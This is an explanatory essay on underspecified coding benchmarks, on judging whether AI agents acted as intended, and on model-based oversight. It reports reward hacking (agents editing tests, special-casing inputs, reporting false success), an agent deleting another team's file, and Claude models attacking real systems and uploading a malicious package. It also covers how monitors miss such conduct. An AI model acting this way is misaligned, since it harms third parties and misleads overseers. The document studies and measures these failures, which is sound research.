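SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, shows how often a description doesn't specify the required behavior. Each task gives a model a problem report and the code from a public Python project. The benchmark then grades the model's repair with hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own repair.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and on whether its tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 from any one of them was enough to remove the task. They flagged 38.3 percent of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. Counting other problems too, they removed 68.3 percent.

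Because one reviewer's objection was enough to mark a description unclear, these figures are higher than a typical reviewer's own rate. If the three reviewers had judged independently, each would have called about 15 percent of the descriptions unclear. If they had always agreed, each would have called 38.3 percent unclear. The typical reviewer's rate is probably between the two.

A user reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. As OpenAI points out, a model first has to work out whether this behavior is intended or a bug. The developers decided to keep ignoring the setting and to warn anyone who used it that it would be removed. The test required the exact wording of that warning, which the developers had chosen only while discussing the fix.

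OpenAI kept 500 tasks that had passed the review and called them SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair, and in 18.8 percent, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. A further 5.1 percent had other problems.

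One test required a function named get_annotation, although the problem report never mentioned that name. Another task described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the difficult tasks OpenAI chose to audit. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16 percent of the full 500. If the other tasks were all sound, a model that relied only on what it was given could score little more than 84 percent without lucky guesses. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

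GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called edit_only that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that this setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. During training, the model had seen a record of the developers' decision, so its success doesn't show that it could infer the decision from the task.

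These audits measure missing information more directly than missing intentions. Many of the answers existed in discussions or other reports that the benchmark left out. *Asking What Matters* (2026) sorted the gaps in 112 badly described SWE-bench tasks and found that 65 percent lacked details of the error, which the person reporting it could often have supplied. *UTBoost* (2025) also found that 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that were too weak.

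OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task and, as a group, counted 249 as broken.

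The July audit is also a rough test of the reply about conventions. The agents could read the surrounding code, which OpenAI says often resolves ordinary ambiguity, but some tasks remained underspecified. The 30 percent figure doesn't show how many, because it also includes tasks with misleading descriptions, overly strict tests, or tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair.

### Asking with example tests

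If the evidence fits two intentions, the simplest remedy is to ask someone. But a person who hasn't thought about equal dates may not understand a question about sort stability. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues built and tested a system, TiCoder, that asks about concrete examples instead (*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, 2024).

A user describes a function, and a language model writes several versions of it along with some tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version and looks for tests on which the versions disagree. It gives each test the score

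score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group)

where one group of versions passes the test and the other fails it. If six versions of the sorting function put Ana first and four put Ben first, a test that expects Ana first scores 4/6, or 0.67. A test with different dates that all ten versions pass scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, because either answer will eliminate many versions.

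The user can answer "pass", "fail" or "undefined". "Pass" removes every version that gives a different result, and "fail" removes every version that gives the result shown. "Undefined" means the function isn't supposed to handle this input, and it removes no versions.

None of these answers means "either order is fine". A user who doesn't care about the order might approve the test because putting Ana first looks reasonable. TiCoder would then discard four acceptable versions and keep the test. Its question was meant to discover what the user required, but it would have added a requirement the user never had, and the test would reject any later version that put Ben first.

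Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 people from industry and universities. Each completed three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. With no questions about tests, they were right 40 percent of the time. When they approved or rejected two tests first, they were right 84 percent of the time. When they had to write the tests' expected results themselves, they were right 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from 40 percent in so small a study.

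One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. The researchers acknowledge that people might not have noticed if the test had wrongly proposed 3. But in another task, everyone rejected the wrong results they were shown, so they weren't approving everything.

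A mistake at this stage removes every correct version, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let people skip a question. The participants had a written description of what the function should do, so the study shows that examples help people apply a known requirement, but not what happens when they have to decide what they want.

In a larger experiment, the researchers also had a reference solution answer the questions in place of a user. On one benchmark, the first answer raised GPT-4-32k's success rate from 67 to 82 percent, and four more raised it only to 84 percent. A few well-chosen questions may therefore be enough for small functions. But a reference solution gives a definite result for every valid input, including inputs a real user has never considered.

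### Whether agents notice what is missing

TiCoder always asks, but an agent working alone first has to notice that it needs an answer. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 tasks in which people had removed or obscured several pieces of essential information. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database didn't say how short a stop had to be. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps.

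The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts. The last two columns show how many of the gaps each model's questions covered and how many of those questions were relevant.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
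| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software repairs | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software repairs | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software repairs | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The models often made an assumption and carried on. But the fall in solved tasks looks especially steep because an agent had to close every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 35 percent chance of closing each gap would close all four in a typical task only 1.5 percent of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the results don't show how often agents face such gaps in ordinary work.

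Many gaps became visible only once an agent had started working. On a database task, Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it could see just the task description. A single round of questions at the beginning would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Newer models do better when told to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 jobs based on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The models received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before building. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the jobs without contacting the client, 49 percent after asking questions and 75 percent when given the full requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra completed 67 percent after asking questions, the most of any model.

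Questions recovered much of the missing information for Luna, but not all of it. When Li and colleagues tested the models' understanding, even requirements that the client had fully explained still led to wrong answers between 2.8 and 6.4 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Coding agents tend to miss details like the order of equal items more often than they miss a program's purpose. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports that three coding agents were most reliable at capturing a task's intent and scope, and weaker on implementation details. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, captured only 42 percent of the expected information about what the data meant.

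In both HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar, the simulated person had a fixed answer to every important question. When the real clients behind SWE-Clar's jobs had changed their minds, Li and colleagues used the final version of the requirement. These benchmarks therefore measure how well an agent recovers an existing intention. They don't cover cases where the client has yet to form one or where two people at the company disagree.

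### A third verdict

A judge that can't ask anyone needs a way to say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. It can do so if it has a third verdict, "undetermined", besides "bug" and "intended". Accuracy alone can't score such a judge, because it doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal to guess. Two numbers are needed:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error rate = wrong answers / cases answered

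Suppose there are 100 behaviors to judge. The available evidence settles whether 80 of them were intended. For the other 20, the developers never recorded what they intended, but they later reveal it so that someone can score the judges.

| Judge | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100 | 14 | 100% | 14% |
| Abstains when unsure | 80 | 5 | 80% | 6% |
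| Answers only the ten easiest cases | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

The judge that always answers gets 4 of the 80 settled cases wrong and guesses wrong on 10 of the 20 unsettled ones. The judge that abstains when unsure declines 4 settled cases and 16 unsettled ones. It gets 3 of the remaining 76 settled cases wrong and 2 of the remaining 4 unsettled ones. The last judge makes no mistakes but declines 90 of the 100 cases, so a low error rate means little unless we also know how many cases the judge answered.

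Which judge is best depends on how heavily we weigh a question to a developer against a wrong verdict. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and a question a penalty of *c*, and the developer's answer is always right. The total penalty is then 14 for the judge that always answers, 5 + 20*c* for the one that abstains when unsure, and 90*c* for the one that answers only easy cases. Abstaining when unsure has the lowest penalty if *c* is between about 0.07 and 0.45. Above that range, always answering is best, and below it, answering only easy cases and asking about nearly everything else is best.

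By the same reasoning, a judge should ask about a single case when its chance of being wrong is greater than *c*. If it has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about the sorting function, it should ask unless asking is more than 0.3 times as bad as making a mistake.

If the programmer never thought about equal dates, no later answer can show that "bug" or "intended" was the correct verdict. The answer key then has to list the case as undetermined and count both of those verdicts as errors. A key with only those two labels would reward guessing. Trinh and colleagues make a similar complaint about ordinary benchmarks, which they say give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question.

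A verdict of "undetermined" can also be wrong. In the example, the cautious judge declined to decide 20 cases, and 16 of them were unsettled, so this verdict was right 80 percent of the time. In the other four, the evidence needed to settle the question existed, but the judge failed to find or understand it.

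## Judging whether an AI agent did what it was meant to do

As with any other system, a judge can ask whether an AI agent did what its principal, the person or organization it acts for, intended. Unlike a sorting function, an agent chooses among possible actions and often writes down its reasons, so a judge can also ask whether the agent itself meant to depart from what its principal wanted. The two answers can differ, because an agent may fail to do what its principal intended without meaning to.

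### The same actions for different reasons

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a calendar program that fails a test, without editing the tests. The test checks that 1900 is not a leap year, and it fails because the function isLeapYear still lacks the century rule. Here are two possible logs with the same actions but different notes from the agent.

| Action | Notes in log A | Notes in log B |
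|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and sees that isLeapYear returns true for 1900 | The test expects false. | The test expects false. |
| Reads the function, which checks only for division by 4 | 1900 must be a one-off exception. | This needs the century rule, but the test covers only 1900. |
| Adds a line that returns false for 1900 | That handles the exception. | That is enough to pass. |
| Tells the developer that leap years now work | Done. | Done. |

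In both logs, the function still treats 2100 as a leap year. The developer wanted correct leap years, so neither agent did what the developer intended. But if the notes are accurate, the agent in log A made a mistake, while the agent in log B knew it was leaving the job undone and reported success anyway.

To decide whether to keep the change, a developer needs an answer to the first question. The second matters more for deciding what to do about the agent. Clearer instructions might have prevented the mistake in log A, but the agent in log B already understood what the developer wanted.

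Researchers can investigate this without settling whether a model has a mind. They can test whether the agent would have acted differently with better information about its principal's wishes. Explaining the century rule to the agent should change what happens in log A and make little difference in log B. Several research groups have run roughly this kind of experiment on real agents.

### What the judge sees

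A model judge usually receives a transcript of the agent's instructions, its actions and their results. Sometimes it also receives the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. To decide whether the agent did what its principal wanted, the judge relies mainly on the instructions, so the verdict is specification-derived. Where the instructions don't cover a case, the judge uses general knowledge of what people tend to want. The agent's reasoning is evidence about the agent but has no authority on what the principal wanted, and it may be unreliable because the agent wrote it.

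METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes using one model to judge both questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was looking for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read transcripts, look for "unintended ways to get a high score" and estimate how likely any cheating was to be deliberate.

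Some transcripts were hard for people to classify too. One task allowed agents to use only a few operations from a programming library. Many agents broke this rule, but METR couldn't tell whether they were trying to get a better score or had forgotten it. In another task, agents tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating.

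The judge raised so many false alarms that METR used it only to choose runs for people to review. It also missed cases. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge found four instances of reward hacking, and a search for suspiciously high scores found three, two of which the judge had also found. If the two methods missed cases independently, there would have been about 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 instances in total, and the judge would have caught two-thirds of them. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it probably overstates the share the judge caught, because a case that one method misses is likely to be hard for the other.

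### Tests that contradict the instructions

Researchers can avoid most disputes about what counts as cheating by designing tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they conflicted with the written description. In some versions they changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In others they kept the original check and added a second one that required a different answer for the same input. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore broken these instructions, perhaps by editing the test or by writing code that recognized the test's input, so the researchers could use the pass rate as a cheating rate.

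GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, passed 76 percent of the repair tasks from SWE-bench in which one expected answer had changed, and 54 percent of those with contradictory checks. It passed only 2.9 percent of short programming problems with one changed answer.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On short problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was above 85 percent with the loosest prompts and 33 percent with the strictest. The loosest prompt told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so an agent that cheated was obeying half of its instructions. But both models still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the researchers removed the instruction to pass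 the tests.

Giving models the option to hand the problem to a person also reduced cheating. On the repair tasks with contradictory checks, it cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhong and colleagues regard every pass as unambiguous cheating, which may be too strong for some of the repair tasks. They confirmed that each altered test rejected the project's original repair, but this doesn't establish that the test conflicted with the task description. OpenAI's audits found that SWE-bench tests often check details the description never mentions. In one published example, the task was to make an error message name a missing attribute instead of the property that used it. The altered test required the message to match both names, so a message that mentioned both would pass, and some developers would see nothing wrong with it.

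### How well judges spotted the cheating

Zhong and colleagues then gave transcripts of successful runs to two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On the short problems, the judges recognized between 86 and 89 percent of the cheating. On the repair tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet 4 recognized 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 recognized 57 to 65 percent. Opus 4 would therefore have missed the cheating in at least 800 of the 2,371 repair transcripts.

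The prompt told the judges to prioritize the description over the tests, treat any change to a test as cheating, and answer "cheating" when unsure. It also warned that an agent might cite compatibility with older versions as an excuse for passing a faulty test. In one run, the task was to stop a database tool from relying on two outdated settings, but the altered test required an outdated setting to take priority. Opus 4.1 complied with the test and explained that it was preserving compatibility. Opus 4, as the judge, still accepted the explanation.

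To estimate false alarms, the researchers ran the same judges on transcripts from the ordinary versions of the tasks. They read some of the flagged transcripts and found real cheating in most of them. The share of ordinary runs flagged is therefore only an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

A second benchmark, TRACE, deliberately includes harmless transcripts (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*). It contains 517 transcripts of programming sessions, 268 with a reward hack and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers reviewed them. The engineers' agreement on whether a transcript contained a hack had a kappa of 0.78. Models from six families judged each transcript either by itself or in a group of five or ten transcripts.

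The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45 percent on single transcripts and 63 percent in groups. The paper sometimes describes this as the share of hacks that the model found, but it defines the measure as a macro F1 score. That is the average of two F1 scores, one that treats hacks as the class to find and one that treats harmless transcripts that way. The difference matters a good deal. On the full collection, a coin flip would score about 50 percent. A judge that raised no false alarms and found only one hack in eight would score about 45 percent:

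- F1 for hacks = 2 × 1 × 0.125 / 1.125 = 0.22
- F1 for harmless transcripts = 2 × 249 / (2 × 249 + 234.5) = 0.68
- average = 0.45

We therefore can't tell from a score of 45 percent how many hacks GPT-5.2 found. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like the judge in this calculation. When it read transcripts one at a time, everything it flagged was a real hack, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read transcripts in groups of ten. Comparing transcripts this way is better suited to training, where a model makes many attempts at the same task, than to supervising one agent doing one job.

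The three best judges unanimously flagged only 3.5 percent of harmless transcripts, although each judge's own false alarm rate could have been higher.

Those three models also agreed with one another on 90.9 percent of verdicts (kappa 0.81), about as often as a model agreed with itself when it judged the same transcripts again. Agreement was perfect for some kinds of hack, such as code that targets specific tests, but only 70 percent for manipulating the style of the code and 57 percent for manipulating the environment in which it runs. Since the same models missed many hacks, they must often have agreed on the wrong verdict.

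### When the user says yes

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each judge to find out why it missed hacks. One common reason was that the user in the transcript had accepted the work. The judges wrote things like "the user explicitly accepted this" and called the transcript harmless.

If the people responsible for a system decide what counts as intended, their approval should be the best evidence of intent, but it settles the question only if they know what they are approving. Microsoft, for example, knows that Excel's calendar includes a day that never existed, and keeps it. But a user who asks an agent for faster code and thanks it for raising a time limit may believe that the code is now faster. A judge therefore has to work out what the user understood before weighing the approval, and the transcript may contain only a thank-you.

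The judges were also too lenient when an agent openly described its inefficient or excessive behavior. Openness is some evidence that the agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone, which bears on the second question, but it doesn't show that the principal wanted the result.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

The models in these benchmarks are about a year old or more, and the best current ones cheat much less on at least some tests. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table's figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

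| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts three kinds of conduct as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Its scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times.

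In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent's principal surely didn't want that, so the label "cheating" fits in that respect. The agent may have known that the other team needed the file, or it may never have checked. "Cheating" suggests that it knew, but the label would be applied either way.

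The rates also depend on how broad the categories are. A benchmark that counted only tampering with the scoring would leave out the deleted file. The best models now cheat so rarely in these scenarios that even a judge with a low false-alarm rate could flag more runs without cheating than runs with it.

### What o3 said about its own conduct

The best-known evidence on whether an agent knows it is cheating comes from METR's tests of o3 in 2025. On METR's general software tasks, o3 reward hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. On a set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see the whole scoring program, it reward hacked more than 43 times as often, or in at least about 30 percent of runs.

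One of these tasks asked for a fast program that would run on a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with a known answer. o3 wrote a program that looked up the answer the scoring code had already worked out, rather than calculating it, and it also interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

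METR concludes that o3 seemed perfectly aware that it was cheating. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its reward hacking was in line with the user's intentions. The ten answers show only that o3 could recognize the plan as unwanted when asked. Another reader seeing the plan for the first time could have done the same, so the answers don't establish that o3 knew this when it wrote the plan.

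A second experiment is more telling because it changed what o3 knew beforehand. METR ran another task 20 times with each of four extra instructions. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to reward hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real-world consequences. If o3 had just misunderstood what the user wanted, these instructions should have helped. METR acknowledges that o3 may have treated the tasks as a game where unusual solutions were welcome, and that it could probably tell the scientific scenario was invented.

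### Newer models and clearer rules

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put similar questions to newer models and got less clear answers. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", within a defined scope. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope or breaks a rule, but says the label doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent. By this definition, cheating attempts ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

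When AISI asked the models about these runs, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged an action but called it permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The same model can evidently produce some transcripts like log A and others like log B, so o3's ten answers aren't representative of models in general, or even of o3.

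AISI's figures come from a model judge that its researchers revised several times to reduce false alarms and checked against cheating that people had found. The researchers treat the figures as a lower bound because the judge may still miss cases.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether clearer rules would stop the cheating. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three prompts, once per combination, and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent of runs with no ban to 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Some models may have cheated less because they now understood the rules, and others because of the threat, but the experiment can't separate the two. A ban seemed to increase cheating for four models, though some of those increases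 could be chance, since each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

Concealment can be better evidence than an agent's answers or reasoning, since an agent that misunderstood its instructions has no obvious reason to hide what it did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, and five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. A lack of concealment is weaker evidence, because an agent may be open about a shortcut it knows nobody asked for.

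### Four incidents at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic publicly changed its view of what its own models had intended. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises built by an outside company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope.

The first question is easy to answer in these cases, since Anthropic wanted its models to attack fictional targets, not real companies. But a judge that relied only on the instructions could have missed this, because they didn't prohibit attacking outside systems and falsely stated that the models couldn't reach any.

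The second question was much harder to answer. On July 30, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. In a longer assessment, last updated on September 10, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

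In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after about 1 percent of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly but hadn't done so while pursuing the task.

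The researchers also edited what the model had just seen at points in the transcript and restarted it from there. When they gave it stronger signs of a real network shortly before it committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it went ahead in around 45 percent of runs both with and without those signs. When a message said outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

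The model seems to have resolved every doubt in favor of carrying on. This doesn't look like log A, because doubt alone didn't stop the model, or quite like log B, because certainty mostly did stop it. People can behave this way too, and courts have long treated recklessness as something between an accident and a deliberate act.

Even a clear instruction lost much of its effect within a few turns. When a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped immediately 90 percent of the time. When three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision, it stopped only 40 percent of the time. Whether telling an agent what was intended would have changed its behavior can therefore depend on how recently it was told.

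### Permission and second thoughts

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company when it found a real one with almost the same name. It recognized that the website was real but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that anything it could reach from the exercise was part of it. Anthropic replayed the attack with different information in the transcript.

| Information added | Runs that went on to interact with the real site |
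|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | about 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Signs that the attack was unauthorized made a difference, but further proof that the company was real did not. In most of the runs that continued after the notice, Opus 4.7 only read pages or data. So it seems to have acted on a mistaken belief that it had permission. The belief was careless, because the model questioned its authorization in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

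Opus 4.7's own answers don't reliably show what it assumed during the attack. When asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When then asked who had authorized it, and whether this covered a real company's live system, it said every time that it had no permission. The second question was strongly leading, and Anthropic found that the phrasing of questions affected its models' answers. The same caution applies to o3's ten answers.

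A single transcript can also lead a judge to give a model too much credit for restraint. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs, so its restraint in the original run may have been partly luck.

Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning. Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify the replayed runs, and people did not check every classification. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

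### Whether to show the judge the agent's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards would have detected the first three incidents it disclosed. One safeguard is a classifier that checks each proposed action against written rules before the agent carries it out. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the rules allowed. The rule was sensible, and the classifier may have applied it as written, but it lacked the information that the targets weren't part of the exercise.

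Another safeguard used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to review transcripts after the event for sabotage and unusually reckless conduct. When the judge could see Mythos 5's written reasoning, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it also accepted the repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the judge flagged about 50 percent.

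Hiding the reasoning had the opposite effect on the research model's transcript. The judge had flagged that incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm, and it flagged nothing when given only the actions. Anthropic says that newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch all of this behavior.

These results suggest that a judge that reads transcripts afterward should make two separate assessments of each one, with and without the agent's reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out is better for deciding whether the principal would have wanted the actions, because the agent's justifications can't sway the judge. Including it can reveal a plan or an admission that the actions don't show. If the two verdicts differ, a person could check the facts the agent's explanation depends on, such as whether a system is really a simulation or whether anyone gave permission.

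## How a judge's errors limit AI oversight of AI

Agents now act far faster than people can read, so developers use models to supervise other models. A person can look into a judge's doubtful verdicts only if there aren't too many of them. With so many actions to judge, even an accurate model can make more mistakes than anyone has time to check.

### A hundred bad actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a month, and 100 of them are unintended. A judge reviews every action, catches 95 percent of the unintended ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. This judge would be excellent, with higher recall than either judge in ImpossibleBench.

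The judge raises 95 correct alarms and also falsely flags 1% of the 999,900 intended actions, or 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all and would find an unintended action roughly once every nine hours.

If *b* is the base rate of unintended actions, *r* is the judge's recall and *f* is the share of intended actions it wrongly flags, then

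precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When only one action in 10,000 is unintended (*b* = 0.0001), precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate, *f*. Raising recall from 95 to 100 percent would add only five correct alarms per million actions. For half of the alarms to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0095 percent, or one false alarm for every 10,500 intended actions.

A small benchmark can't confirm that a judge's false alarm rate is very low. TRACE, for instance, contains 249 harmless transcripts. A judge that made no mistakes on them could still have a false alarm rate of up to 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

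One remedy is to have a second judge review only the flagged actions. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it keeps about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones. It can't recover the five unintended actions that the first judge missed, and it dismisses about five more.

The company could also ask the judge a narrower question, such as whether a deletion was intended. In one of Gray Swan's test scenarios, an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. Suppose that 5,000 of the million actions delete something, and that 40 of the 100 unintended actions are among them. If the judge reviews only deletions, the base rate of unintended actions is 1 in 125 instead of 1 in 10,000.

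| Procedure | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, all actions | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second judge reviews the alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| One judge, deletions only | 38 | 50 | 43% |

The narrower question may also be easier to answer. If the system records who owns each file, an ordinary program can check whether an agent deleted someone else's, without a model guessing what anyone intended. But this procedure misses the other 60 unintended actions, and someone has to anticipate each kind of harm before writing a question about it.

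The second judge seems to do better, removing 99 percent of the false alarms and few of the correct ones, but only if the two judges make independent mistakes.

### Two judges that miss the same things

Now suppose that two judges each review every action, that an alarm from either one counts, and that each misses a share *p* of the unintended actions. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each judge's average score is *p*. Because 1 and 0 are their own squares, the average squared score is also *p*, so the variance is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both judges miss, minus *p*². The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the variance:

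*ρ* = (P(both miss) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two judges each miss 10 percent of the unintended actions and their misses are independent, the correlation *ρ* is 0 and both judges miss the same 1 percent. If *ρ* is 0.5, both miss the same 5.5 percent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The second judge then misses 55 percent of the actions the first one misses, instead of 10 percent.

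Adding more judges may not help much. For example, the judges' errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if the judges always gave the same verdict on half of the cases and erred independently on the other half. A third such judge would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, and no number of judges could bring it below 5 percent.

The same formula applies to false alarms. In the company's case, a correlation of 0.5 means the second judge repeats about half of the first judge's false alarms. About 5,050 false alarms would remain, along with 93 correct ones, so the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 0.9 to 1.8 percent.

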